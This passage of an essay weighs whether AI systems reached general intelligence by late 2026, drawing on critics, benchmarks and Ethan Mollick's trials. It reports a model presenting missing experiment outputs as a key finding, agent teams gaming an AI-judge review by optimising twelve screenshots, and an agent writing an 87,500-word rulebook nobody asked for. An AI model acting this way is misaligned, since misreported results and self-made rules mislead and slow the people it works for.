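If he cared only about the money, he therefore had to be at least 91% sure to accept those odds. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten.

Roytburg gives three of the tasks as examples of what a well-educated adult can do: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. The first is a strange thing to expect of a well-educated adult. Marcus and Brundage took their list from two of Marcus's essays, one of which was about matching leading humans, so the list mixes two standards. Forrester argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus had helped write, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and would have been a fairer test of Huang's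 claim.

### The case that it has not arrived

Marcus and two colleagues had already answered the *Nature* argument in the same journal. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to the third step, that behaviour is enough to judge by, and the fourth, that models have breadth and depth. They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, so even a long list of high scores is little evidence of how a system copes with novelty and changing goals.

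On the third step, they point out that two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent experiment, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually still gave a confident verdict.

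Some of their other evidence is now weaker. They dismissed the mathematical results of early 2026 as a recombination of known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes open only because few people had worked on them, but that criticism is hard to make of the Navier–Stokes result.

Much of Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, published in June, explains why benchmarks make models look more capable than they are. GPT-4, for example, did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, probably because it had already seen the earlier problems or very similar ones. Exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, can also mislead, because a language model, unlike a human candidate, may have memorised thousands of books and much of the internet. Mitchell adds that jobs are more than collections of separate tasks,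 so a model that could do every task on a list might still not be able to do the job.

Her other argument is about the kind of mistakes the models make. They answer the same question differently when it is reworded, and they summarise books that do not exist as confidently as real ones. Mitchell concludes that whatever internal models of the world they may have, "those internal models are not like ours". This does not surprise her, since people learn by acting on the world, out of curiosity and because they care what happens, whereas a language model starts by predicting text.

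Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, goes further. He thinks that language models lack the brain's way of learning, which keeps working throughout life and lets a person figure out new things without a teacher. A language model begins as an imitator of human text, and Byrnes believes that no amount of later training will make it learn as the brain does, though he doesn't claim to have shown this.

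To show how much is missing, he asked in 2025 whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He thought current systems were nowhere near this. If people were like these models, he suggested, they could do parts of the job, but other intelligent beings, perhaps angels, would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on course.

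One critic called this an insane standard, since almost nobody can build a giant company and the few who can need years, so nearly all of humanity would fail the test for general intelligence. Byrnes replied that he had never meant it as a definition. He said he had chosen an example so obviously out of reach that it would startle people who cannot imagine what would be left once a model passes PhD-level exams. The critic agreed that AGI should be able to figure out things it does not know, but said that people vary widely in this ability and that founding a giant company is far beyond most of them.

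Byrnes's reply serves his purpose by showing that a model can pass every exam and still have a great deal left to learn. To show that the models lack general intelligence, he would need a test that ordinary people pass, such as running a small business. Millions of people with no special talent run a market stall or a hairdresser's for years without anyone assigning their tasks. When Anthropic's Claude ran a small shop in 2025, it sold metal cubes at a loss. Later models would do better, but how long they can run a business alone is a more useful measure than the size of the company.

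Huang and Byrnes used nearly the same test and reached opposite answers. Huang's version required only a company that reached a billion dollars once, while Byrnes's required one that earned a billion dollars every year without help. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that it is "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent on its own, builds a billion-dollar business.

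### Are the models' gaps like ours?

The *Nature* argument makes no distinction between kinds of gaps in ability. On this view, if a tax lawyer's inability to read an X-ray does not count against general intelligence, neither should a language model's inability to do some simple visual task. The two gaps may differ in three ways.

The first is predictability. Tax lawyers and the people around them know roughly what tax lawyers cannot do. One commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor could predict which of their own answers were likely to be wrong, and that others could check those predictions against the professor's actual mistakes. The philosopher Elisa Freschi likewise objected to comparing a model's fabrications with false memories, because the two kinds of error arise differently and can look nothing alike.

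The second is where the gaps lie. Most human gaps are between fields, while models also have gaps within a single skill. The best models on Kelly and colleagues' elementary exam could solve every group of related questions if given a few tries, but they did not get each question right every time. Halperin gave GPT-5.6 a practical test by asking it to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours".

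These two differences are real, but people have strange gaps in their abilities too. Most of us cannot remember a list of twenty random digits after hearing it once, and we fall for optical illusions even after someone has explained them. Another commenter, David Duffy, compared the models with patients who have neurological conditions. People with Korsakoff's syndrome have great trouble forming new memories and often invent things to fill the gaps, yet we would not say they have stopped being generally intelligent. The models' gaps are odder and less predictable than those of a healthy adult, but that alone doesn't seem to show that the models lack general intelligence.

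The third difference, which matters more, is what happens after someone points out the gap. The lawyer could learn to read X-rays in a few years and a new filing system in a few days. In the *Nature* argument, the lawyer counts as generally intelligent despite the gap, but that is largely because we expect the lawyer to be able to close it. If a gap in a model closes only when its developer trains the model again, the comparison fails on this point.

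It is unclear how far that is true of the newest models. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while it played them, so it can close some gaps by itself, at least within a session. It can also use notes to carry lessons into later sessions. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing things down, as long as it learns and adapts as people expect. He said written notes had gone "unreasonably far".

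He also said that OpenAI staff had carefully written instructions over the year to teach earlier models how the company does things, and that a number of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better methods without them. If that holds more widely, some gaps that once needed help have closed on their own, as the scattered-gaps reading predicts. But this is one executive's account of his own product, and he gave no measurements.

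### What unhuman mistakes imply

Mitchell reasonably infers unhuman internal models from unhuman mistakes, but it doesn't follow that the language models are less general. A system could think quite differently from us, make mistakes that no person would make, and still cope with as many new situations as we do. The *Nature* article is consistent with Mitchell's view that the models are alien. It argues only against the claim that general intelligence has to take the human form.

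The premise may also be getting weaker. In psychological tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did poorly on much the same questions as people did.

But models make mistakes that people wouldn't, which weakens the third step of the *Nature* argument, that we should judge machines by the same evidence as people. A good result is evidence of untested abilities only if abilities tend to occur together, and they do so less reliably in models than in people.

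Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with broad competence passes a certain exam 90% of the time, and a person without it 10% of the time. If we start out undecided, a pass raises the probability of broad competence to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1} = 0.9.$$

Now suppose a model has practised on thousands of similar papers, so that it would pass 60% of the time even without broad competence. The same pass raises the probability of broad competence only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. We can apply the same rules of evidence to both and still fairly conclude less from the model's result.

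The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this point on Daily Nous with a different example. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is a fruit. If you knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some might be on the shelf, a quick look would no longer be enough, and it would not be biased to check more closely.

The four academics can reply that evidence accumulates even though no single test is decisive, and they are right about that too. In the example, each pass by the model multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and each pass by the person multiplies them by 9. Six passes by the model therefore raise the odds slightly more than one pass by the person (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4). That holds only if the exams are independent, which is unlikely when they all resemble the same training material. Success on tasks that nobody trained the model for is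 much stronger evidence, so Astra's success on hidden games supports the *Nature* conclusion better than the exams and medals available to the four academics in February.

Maudlin also used an old argument against judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In principle, a gigantic table could store a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. He accepted that such a table could never exist, but said the example still showed that unintelligent things can behave perfectly well.

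The size of the lookup table matters for actual machines, however. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has to fit into a few racks of computers, so it cannot be such a table and must work out most of its answers by some more compact method. The argument proves that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but it gives little reason to doubt that a real system's behaviour across many unfamiliar tasks is strong evidence of intelligence.

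### One person, a typical adult or every expert

Much of the dispute is about whom the models have to match. In this invented example, a doctor, a lawyer, a mechanic and a language model each get scores out of 100 on three tasks.

| Task | Doctor | Lawyer | Mechanic | Average of the three people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an illness | 90 | 30 | 25 | 48 | 85 |
| Drafting a contract | 25 | 90 | 20 | 45 | 80 |
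| Finding a fault in an engine | 15 | 20 | 90 | 42 | 40 |
| Average | 43 | 47 | 45 | 45 | 68 |

The model easily beats any one person, with an average more than 20 points higher and a better score on two tasks out of three. It falls just short when compared with the average person on each task, because of the engine. It loses to the best person on every task. Someone could use these same scores to claim that AGI arrived long ago, is about to arrive or is still some way off, depending on the comparison.

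The *Nature* argument uses the first comparison, which is the natural one if the question is whether machines have the same sort of ability as an individual human. A few people go further and remove the level of performance from the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were clumsy but general, because there was no fixed limit to what users could ask them to do. He and Peter Norvig had made the same argument in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, where they compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

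This use of the word is consistent, but it makes unevenness irrelevant by definition. GPT-3 would probably count as general even though it could not add four-digit numbers, so you can know that a system is general in this sense and still know very little about what you can rely on it to do.

Researchers who measure AGI usually use the second comparison, with a typical or well-educated adult at every kind of task. *A Definition of AGI* and Morris and colleagues both use it, although few adults would meet this standard themselves.

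The third comparison, with all experts together, is the one that matters to employers and governments. A system that could replace doctors, lawyers and mechanics would change the economy far more than one that could replace a single person. But this comparison is too strict as a test for general intelligence, because no person has ever passed it.

Comparing present skills also leaves out what people could learn. The doctor scores 15 on the engine today but might score 60 after a year in a garage, and a fair comparison would count that potential. Chollet's definition and Byrnes's argument both support counting it, as does the AI researcher Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. Bach told Musser that he would expect such a system to have read far less than people and still learn and reason better. That seems to ask for more than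 general intelligence, but judging systems by how well they learn is sensible. The fairest standard would be one ordinary adult, including whatever that adult could learn to do in a reasonable time. By that standard, the models are ahead at almost everything people learn by reading, but behind at much of what people learn by doing a job for a year.

### Which kind of system would get there first

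If the models are nearly general, the methods that produced them should be enough to reach general intelligence. Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models can go was settled, and that "it is going to go to AGI". Agüera y Arcas offers a reason to expect this, which is that predicting language well requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering it makes all other abilities possible. Musser notes that language is a separate faculty in people, and that patients who lose it through brain damage can still play chess and do mathematics. But Agüera y Arcas thinks language and reasoning are not separate in the models.

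On the other side, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence (quoted in The Yale Review). The leading models now also learn from images and from practice with automatic rewards, so this claim, even if true, no longer applies to them. Byrnes's version is harder to dismiss. If the models lack the brain's way of learning, more of the same training will give them more skills but not the ability to acquire skills unaided, and the first real AGI will come from someone who finds an algorithm closer to the brain's. On this view, the models' rising scores are of very little use in predicting when that will happen.

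A common reply to Byrnes is that the labs have so far had little reason to look for another method because the current one keeps improving, and that they could redirect thousands of researchers and enormous budgets if it stalled. Language models could also become good enough at AI research to find the missing algorithm themselves. They would then lead to AGI, as Brockman claims, even though Byrnes was right about what they lack.

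This possibility became more important on November 13, 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In December 2025 he had argued that the labs would not need to train models on browsers and spreadsheets if the models could learn on the job. He wrote in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

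Even after changing his mind, Patel does not agree with Huang, because a forecast for 2030 implies that the models have not reached that level yet. He also uses the strictest of the three standards, the best experts in every field. Progress in mathematics is ambiguous evidence about general intelligence, because a computer can check a proof, and both readings predict fast progress where such checking is possible. It is more informative about the forecast for AI research. Much of that work also has automatic scores, such as how fast a program runs or how accurately a newly trained network predicts text, so the methods that worked in mathematics could plausibly work there. Choosing which experiments are worth months of computing is harder to score, and an AI that excelled at everything else in the field might still depend on people for that.

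## The end of 2026: which gaps remain and whether they share a cause

The mathematical ability that changed Patel's mind kept improving through the autumn. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof for the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the equations behind the strong nuclear force. GPT-6 Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI published a second result with Astra, on unusually large gaps between primes, which improved part of a formula that had stood for over 80 years.

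The same model does much worse at ordinary work on a computer.

| Kind of task | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | None given |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | None given |
| Long professional tasks | Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | None given |
| Office automation | AutomationBench | 41.4% | None given |
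| Research and design work at Epoch AI | Epoch Automation Reports | 65% | 100% is acceptable work from an employee |
| A strategy game at its hardest setting | Slay the Spire | 17% | About 85% for top players |

On the first four tests, OpenAI compares Astra only with other models, so we cannot tell whether an office worker would beat 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of these tests may be hard for people too. A low score on those would be weak evidence of jaggedness, which depends on how human abilities vary across tasks. The OSWorld score also includes credit for partly finished tasks.

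### Work that an employer would accept

In Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on 11 tasks against the requirements they would set for a colleague. The tasks included designing a graphic, drafting a short research article and planning a study. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one unaided attempt at each task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

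Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 performed about equally, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite seeing many examples of Epoch's clean house style.

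Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the average down, so a flat score on such a test would not mean that progress had stopped. In a follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

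Newer models are better at completing a full simulated workday. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which responsibilities change over nine simulated hours and the model must follow an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

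The best models have become good at Slay the Spire, a card game that takes hundreds of linked decisions, but they are still far from expert. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months these models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic setting. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%. Because the game is nearly ten years old, they also tested its 2026 sequel, about which models know much less. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players, who have played for hundreds of hours, win about 95%. Models therefore do not depend entirely on what they have read about a game.

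Physical work is probably the models' weakest area. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, while people succeed at close to 100%. But Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it never trained for. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it beat the other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots in tests with a simulated two-armed robot. Simulated results may not carry over to real homes, and Anthropic's video of real robots unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube gives no success rate. If the gain does carry over, it is the sort of improvement without specific training that we would expect on the scattered-gaps reading.

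### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick had early access to Fable 5.2 and gave it a series of large and unusual tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he counts a system as an AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

In his simplest trial, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. As far as he knows, no public instructions for this exist. Fable read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob, and wrote six games, including one about cracking a safe. The games worked the first time, and he reports no flaws.

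Mollick then asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning, before the projects go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%. But Mollick stopped the project before it took any money, partly because the plan assumed infrastructure that did not exist yet. The trial therefore tested whether a model can plan a business, but not whether it can run one, which is harder.

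The third job was to recreate a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works on the reading list, read Auden's published scholarship, and annotated the poems with Auden's own comments. It also set up other agents to criticise every word and check the facts. Mollick found no major errors.

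Mollick did find a lack of taste. The first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which he called "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but had noticed none of them by itself. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model or his own vague instructions.

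In the fourth trial, Fable had to find an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research and answer it. According to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Mollick first thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But Fable answered every criticism by adding another analysis and never removed anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

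The same habit caused more trouble in a larger project. Fable can direct a very large team of copies of itself. A thousand of them wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours with almost no human help, a job that had earlier taken 11 days and a researcher's guidance. Mollick had such a team build three-dimensional worlds out of code, and it made 328 in two days. Their quality varied, and three groups had separately built a whirlwind of animals, using reindeer, manta rays and storks respectively. He told the team to stop building and polish what it had.

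A few days later, the team was releasing only about a dozen worlds a day. It had turned "polish" into an exam in which AI judges voted on 12 screenshots, and a new version had to beat the old one. Groups soon learned to improve just those 12 views. The main agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning the team had an 84-section handbook that Mollick had not asked for. Every new problem led to a new rule, and nobody deleted old ones. After 12 days the handbook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and approving one world took nearly a day. Mollick then had Fable set up a second team to act as management consultants. Output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day, with most of the quality checks still in place.

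Mollick pointed out that if creating a bureaucracy disqualified someone from general intelligence, many people would fail too. He was more bothered that the critics and judges in nearly every project looked for faults and added corrections, but none of them checked whether the work had become too long, repetitive or dull, so he had to ask.

This is why Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, or "Jagged AGI", the phrase he had used for o3 and Gemini 2.5 in April 2025. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, he said he did not know whether those two models were AGI and that their main problem was unreliability. By November 2026 he thought simple errors and made-up facts were no longer the main problem, and the remaining weakness was in judgment, which he found harder to describe. He kept the term although the gaps it covered had narrowed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes him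 wondering "a bit anxiously" how long this phase would last.

Mollick is one experienced user, and his trials had no comparison group. But he chose jobs that developers are unlikely to have trained for, and a keyboard hack, a poetry course and a business plan have little in common. The strengths are therefore good evidence of breadth. The weaknesses are informative for the same reason, since the failure to notice when the work as a whole had gone wrong appeared in the course, the paper and the worlds.

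### The limitations that experts listed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what stood between current models and systems that could automate most cognitive work. Its report identifies eight limitations, and AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six of them. Some of the list is already out of date.

| Limitation | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
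| Tasks whose results are hard to verify | Still a clear weakness, as in Epoch AI's and Mollick's trials |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Much improved, especially in software |
| Messy, complex environments | Improved, but only a few models got through most simulated workdays |
| Reliability, including false confidence | Improved, but not solved |
| Adapting and learning on the job | Partly covered by written notes |
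| Original insight | Overcome in parts of mathematics, less clear elsewhere |

Most of the experts had considered the failure to produce original scientific insights a major shortcoming, citing AI-written papers that recycled old ideas or followed dull hypotheses. The Yang–Mills proof is hard to describe that way. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results are weaker evidence that models can choose interesting questions, because people usually supply the famous ones.

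AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger and better-trained language models to be enough for AGI. They may have been less likely to name a limitation that would require a new kind of system, such as the brain-like learning that Byrnes thinks is missing.

### A missing training signal

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that many of the remaining gaps have one source. Language models learn from what people write and do, but this material seldom records the thinking behind it. A finished essay, for example, does not show the openings the writer abandoned or the moment the writer realised the argument was not working. Mineault and colleagues use "cognitive dark matter" for mental abilities that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, including metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility (changing approach when one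 fails), lifelong learning and social reasoning.

Their example is a request for a web page on which to practise three chess positions, each with a checkmate in one move. Three leading models from late 2025 could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but they often failed the task by supplying impossible positions. In one, Black was already in check on White's turn. The program had loaded a chess library that could have detected this. They argue that a novice programmer might struggle with the moving pieces but would at least check that the page worked.

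They also have a quantitative argument, about how success falls as tasks get longer. If a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is $e^{-\lambda t}$, where λ is the risk. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then a fixed fraction of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.5)} \approx 0.32.$$

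GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have ratios close to this. The ratio is about 0.2 from GPT-4 onwards and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that the risk falls as the task goes on, as it would for someone who notices mistakes and recovers.

A standard family of curves for this kind of problem, $2^{-(t/t_{50})^k}$, illustrates the difference. Choosing *k* to match each ratio gives these chances of success.

| | Ratio | Task of length *t*₅₀ | Four times as long | Ten times as long |
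|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.32 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 0.2 | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| People | 0.04 | 50% | 32% | 21% |

The 50% length grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the ratio barely changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models have improved by making fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them.

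That is the best numerical evidence for a shared deficit, but it has an alternative explanation. The people in such a comparison differ in expertise. If some know the software well and finish almost any task while others get stuck on short ones, their combined results would show the same slow decline even if nobody ever recovered from a mistake. Part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.2 may therefore reflect differences between people, which a single model doesn't have.

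The proposed remedy is to train models on records of thinking, such as people's eye movements, what they say aloud while solving a problem, and their brain activity. Small studies have improved audio and video models by training them on brain recordings, but large datasets for abilities like flexibility do not yet exist. Models probably do not need them, either. Reasoning models learned to go back when an approach failed by practicing with a verifiable reward, without any record of how people do it. If training can produce some metacognition that way, the training signal for the missing abilities need not come from records of human thinking.

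### What memory tools can and cannot replace

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, as people get better at a job by doing it. Some experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without it. Training a released model on one new subject after another tends to damage what it already knew. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* counts the ability to avoid this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the lasting human advantages.

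Written memory is the usual substitute. In long sessions, this has usually meant compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. OpenAI points out that each summary can lose details, such as why a repair failed. In its coding tool Codex, Astra can instead keep notes that carry over unchanged, and search the full record of earlier work for anything the notes left out. For facts, this may be better than human memory, since few people can remember the exact wording of a request from three weeks ago.

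Notes are a poorer substitute for skill. One reason is that an agent using Fable's handbook had to reread the rules before it could follow them, while an employee who has learned the rules does not. The handbook's 87,500 words come to roughly 117,000 tokens, at about four tokens for every three words. Each reading costs 93 cents at Fable's list price of $8 per million tokens and leaves less of the context window for the work.

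Some skills are also hard to write down. Top players of Slay the Spire can explain many of their choices, but a beginner who read the explanations would not reach an 85% win rate. Someone has to decide which notes are worth keeping, too. Fable recorded its lessons diligently, but its notes became the problem because no agent removed the rules that no longer helped.

Better memory would not fix every failure on long tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated business for a long time, every tested model sometimes failed and could not recover. These failures had no clear connection to the size of the model's context window. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so such failures have probably become less common, but the result suggests that losing track of a goal and forgetting information are separate problems.

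### Checkable and open-ended work

AISI found that models already perform like human experts in some fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, but lag in other work. A weakness in open-ended work would limit AI's effect on the economy, but other things could limit it too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of change in society to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on progress in capabilities. If they are right, slow economic effects are weak evidence that the models lack general ability.

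The evidence for a gap is good. The models Epoch AI tested did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments. Mowshowitz notes that the older Claude Opus 5.5 still outperforms Fable 5.2 on two tests in which a judge assesses the finished work, although Fable does better on most others.

It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. A fairer comparison is the share of remaining failures that a new model removes. The scores below are OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra.

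| Test | Sol | Astra | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |

Mathematics improved most and design hardly at all, as one would expect if the gap were growing. But software engineering, where tests can check the result, improved as little as design. This comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, but it suggests that verifiability helps a great deal without guaranteeing progress.

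Models are also improving at open-ended work. In an earlier attempt to automate the work of an Epoch AI researcher, models failed every task, but by October 2026 the best ones met two-thirds of the requirements on a broader set of tasks. Mowshowitz highlights a large gain by Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. The gap could still widen if models improve faster at checkable work, but there is no sign that they have stopped improving at open-ended work.

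### One cause or several

Sorting the gaps by their likely cause gives several groups.

| Remaining gap | Likely cause | Evidence against that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing that work is dull, bloated or built on a mistake | Few automatic scores for purpose or taste | Fable fixed such problems in minutes once told |
| Falling short of expert players and experienced staff | No lasting learning from experience | Notes replace some of it, and new models improve quickly without it |
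| Office tasks across many programs | Little practice in such settings | Astra's score more than doubled, but after targeted training |
| Household tasks | Too little physical practice | Fable improved at controlling robots without specific training |
| Uneven skill at software engineering | Company priorities | Differences between leading models are fairly small |

A single cause for most of these gaps would favour the non-general reading, because it would mean that models lack something people use in nearly every job. The best candidate is the ability to judge one's own work as a whole. Lacking it would explain the joyless Auden course, the 182-page paper, the handbook, Astra's false finding in the pilot experiment and the impossible chess positions. These came from different companies' models and had little in common as tasks.

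The last two rows do not fit that explanation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 valuable fields but still calls it bad at software engineering. A general lack of judgment would not make one company's model weaker in a subject where a rival does well. This looks like an ordinary difference in what the companies worked on, and robots' trouble with housework has separate, obvious causes.

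Even the candidate for a shared deficit may be less fundamental than it looks. Fable's consultants were copies of the model that had built the bureaucracy, and they largely repaired it. The model could evidently recognise the problem when asked to look, so part of the gap may be an elicitation gap, which a better setup or instruction would close. If the scattered-gaps reading is right, developers could train a model to step back and check whether its work still serves the purpose, and several failures would disappear together.

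But Mollick had to notice that something was wrong before he could send in the consultants, and Fable had not noticed. A new employee also produces work that is too long, but after a few corrections from a manager, the employee starts to see the problem without help, even on a different kind of project. A model retains the correction only while it stays in the text or the notes, so weak judgment and the lack of lasting learning make each other worse.

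One could test this by telling a model to watch for bloat, then giving it a month of unrelated projects with no further feedback. If its work stayed lean on projects as different as a poem, a budget and a set of 3D worlds, then what looked like poor judgment was mostly a missing habit. If it went wrong in a new way each time, that would be much stronger evidence than any single failure that its abilities are not general.
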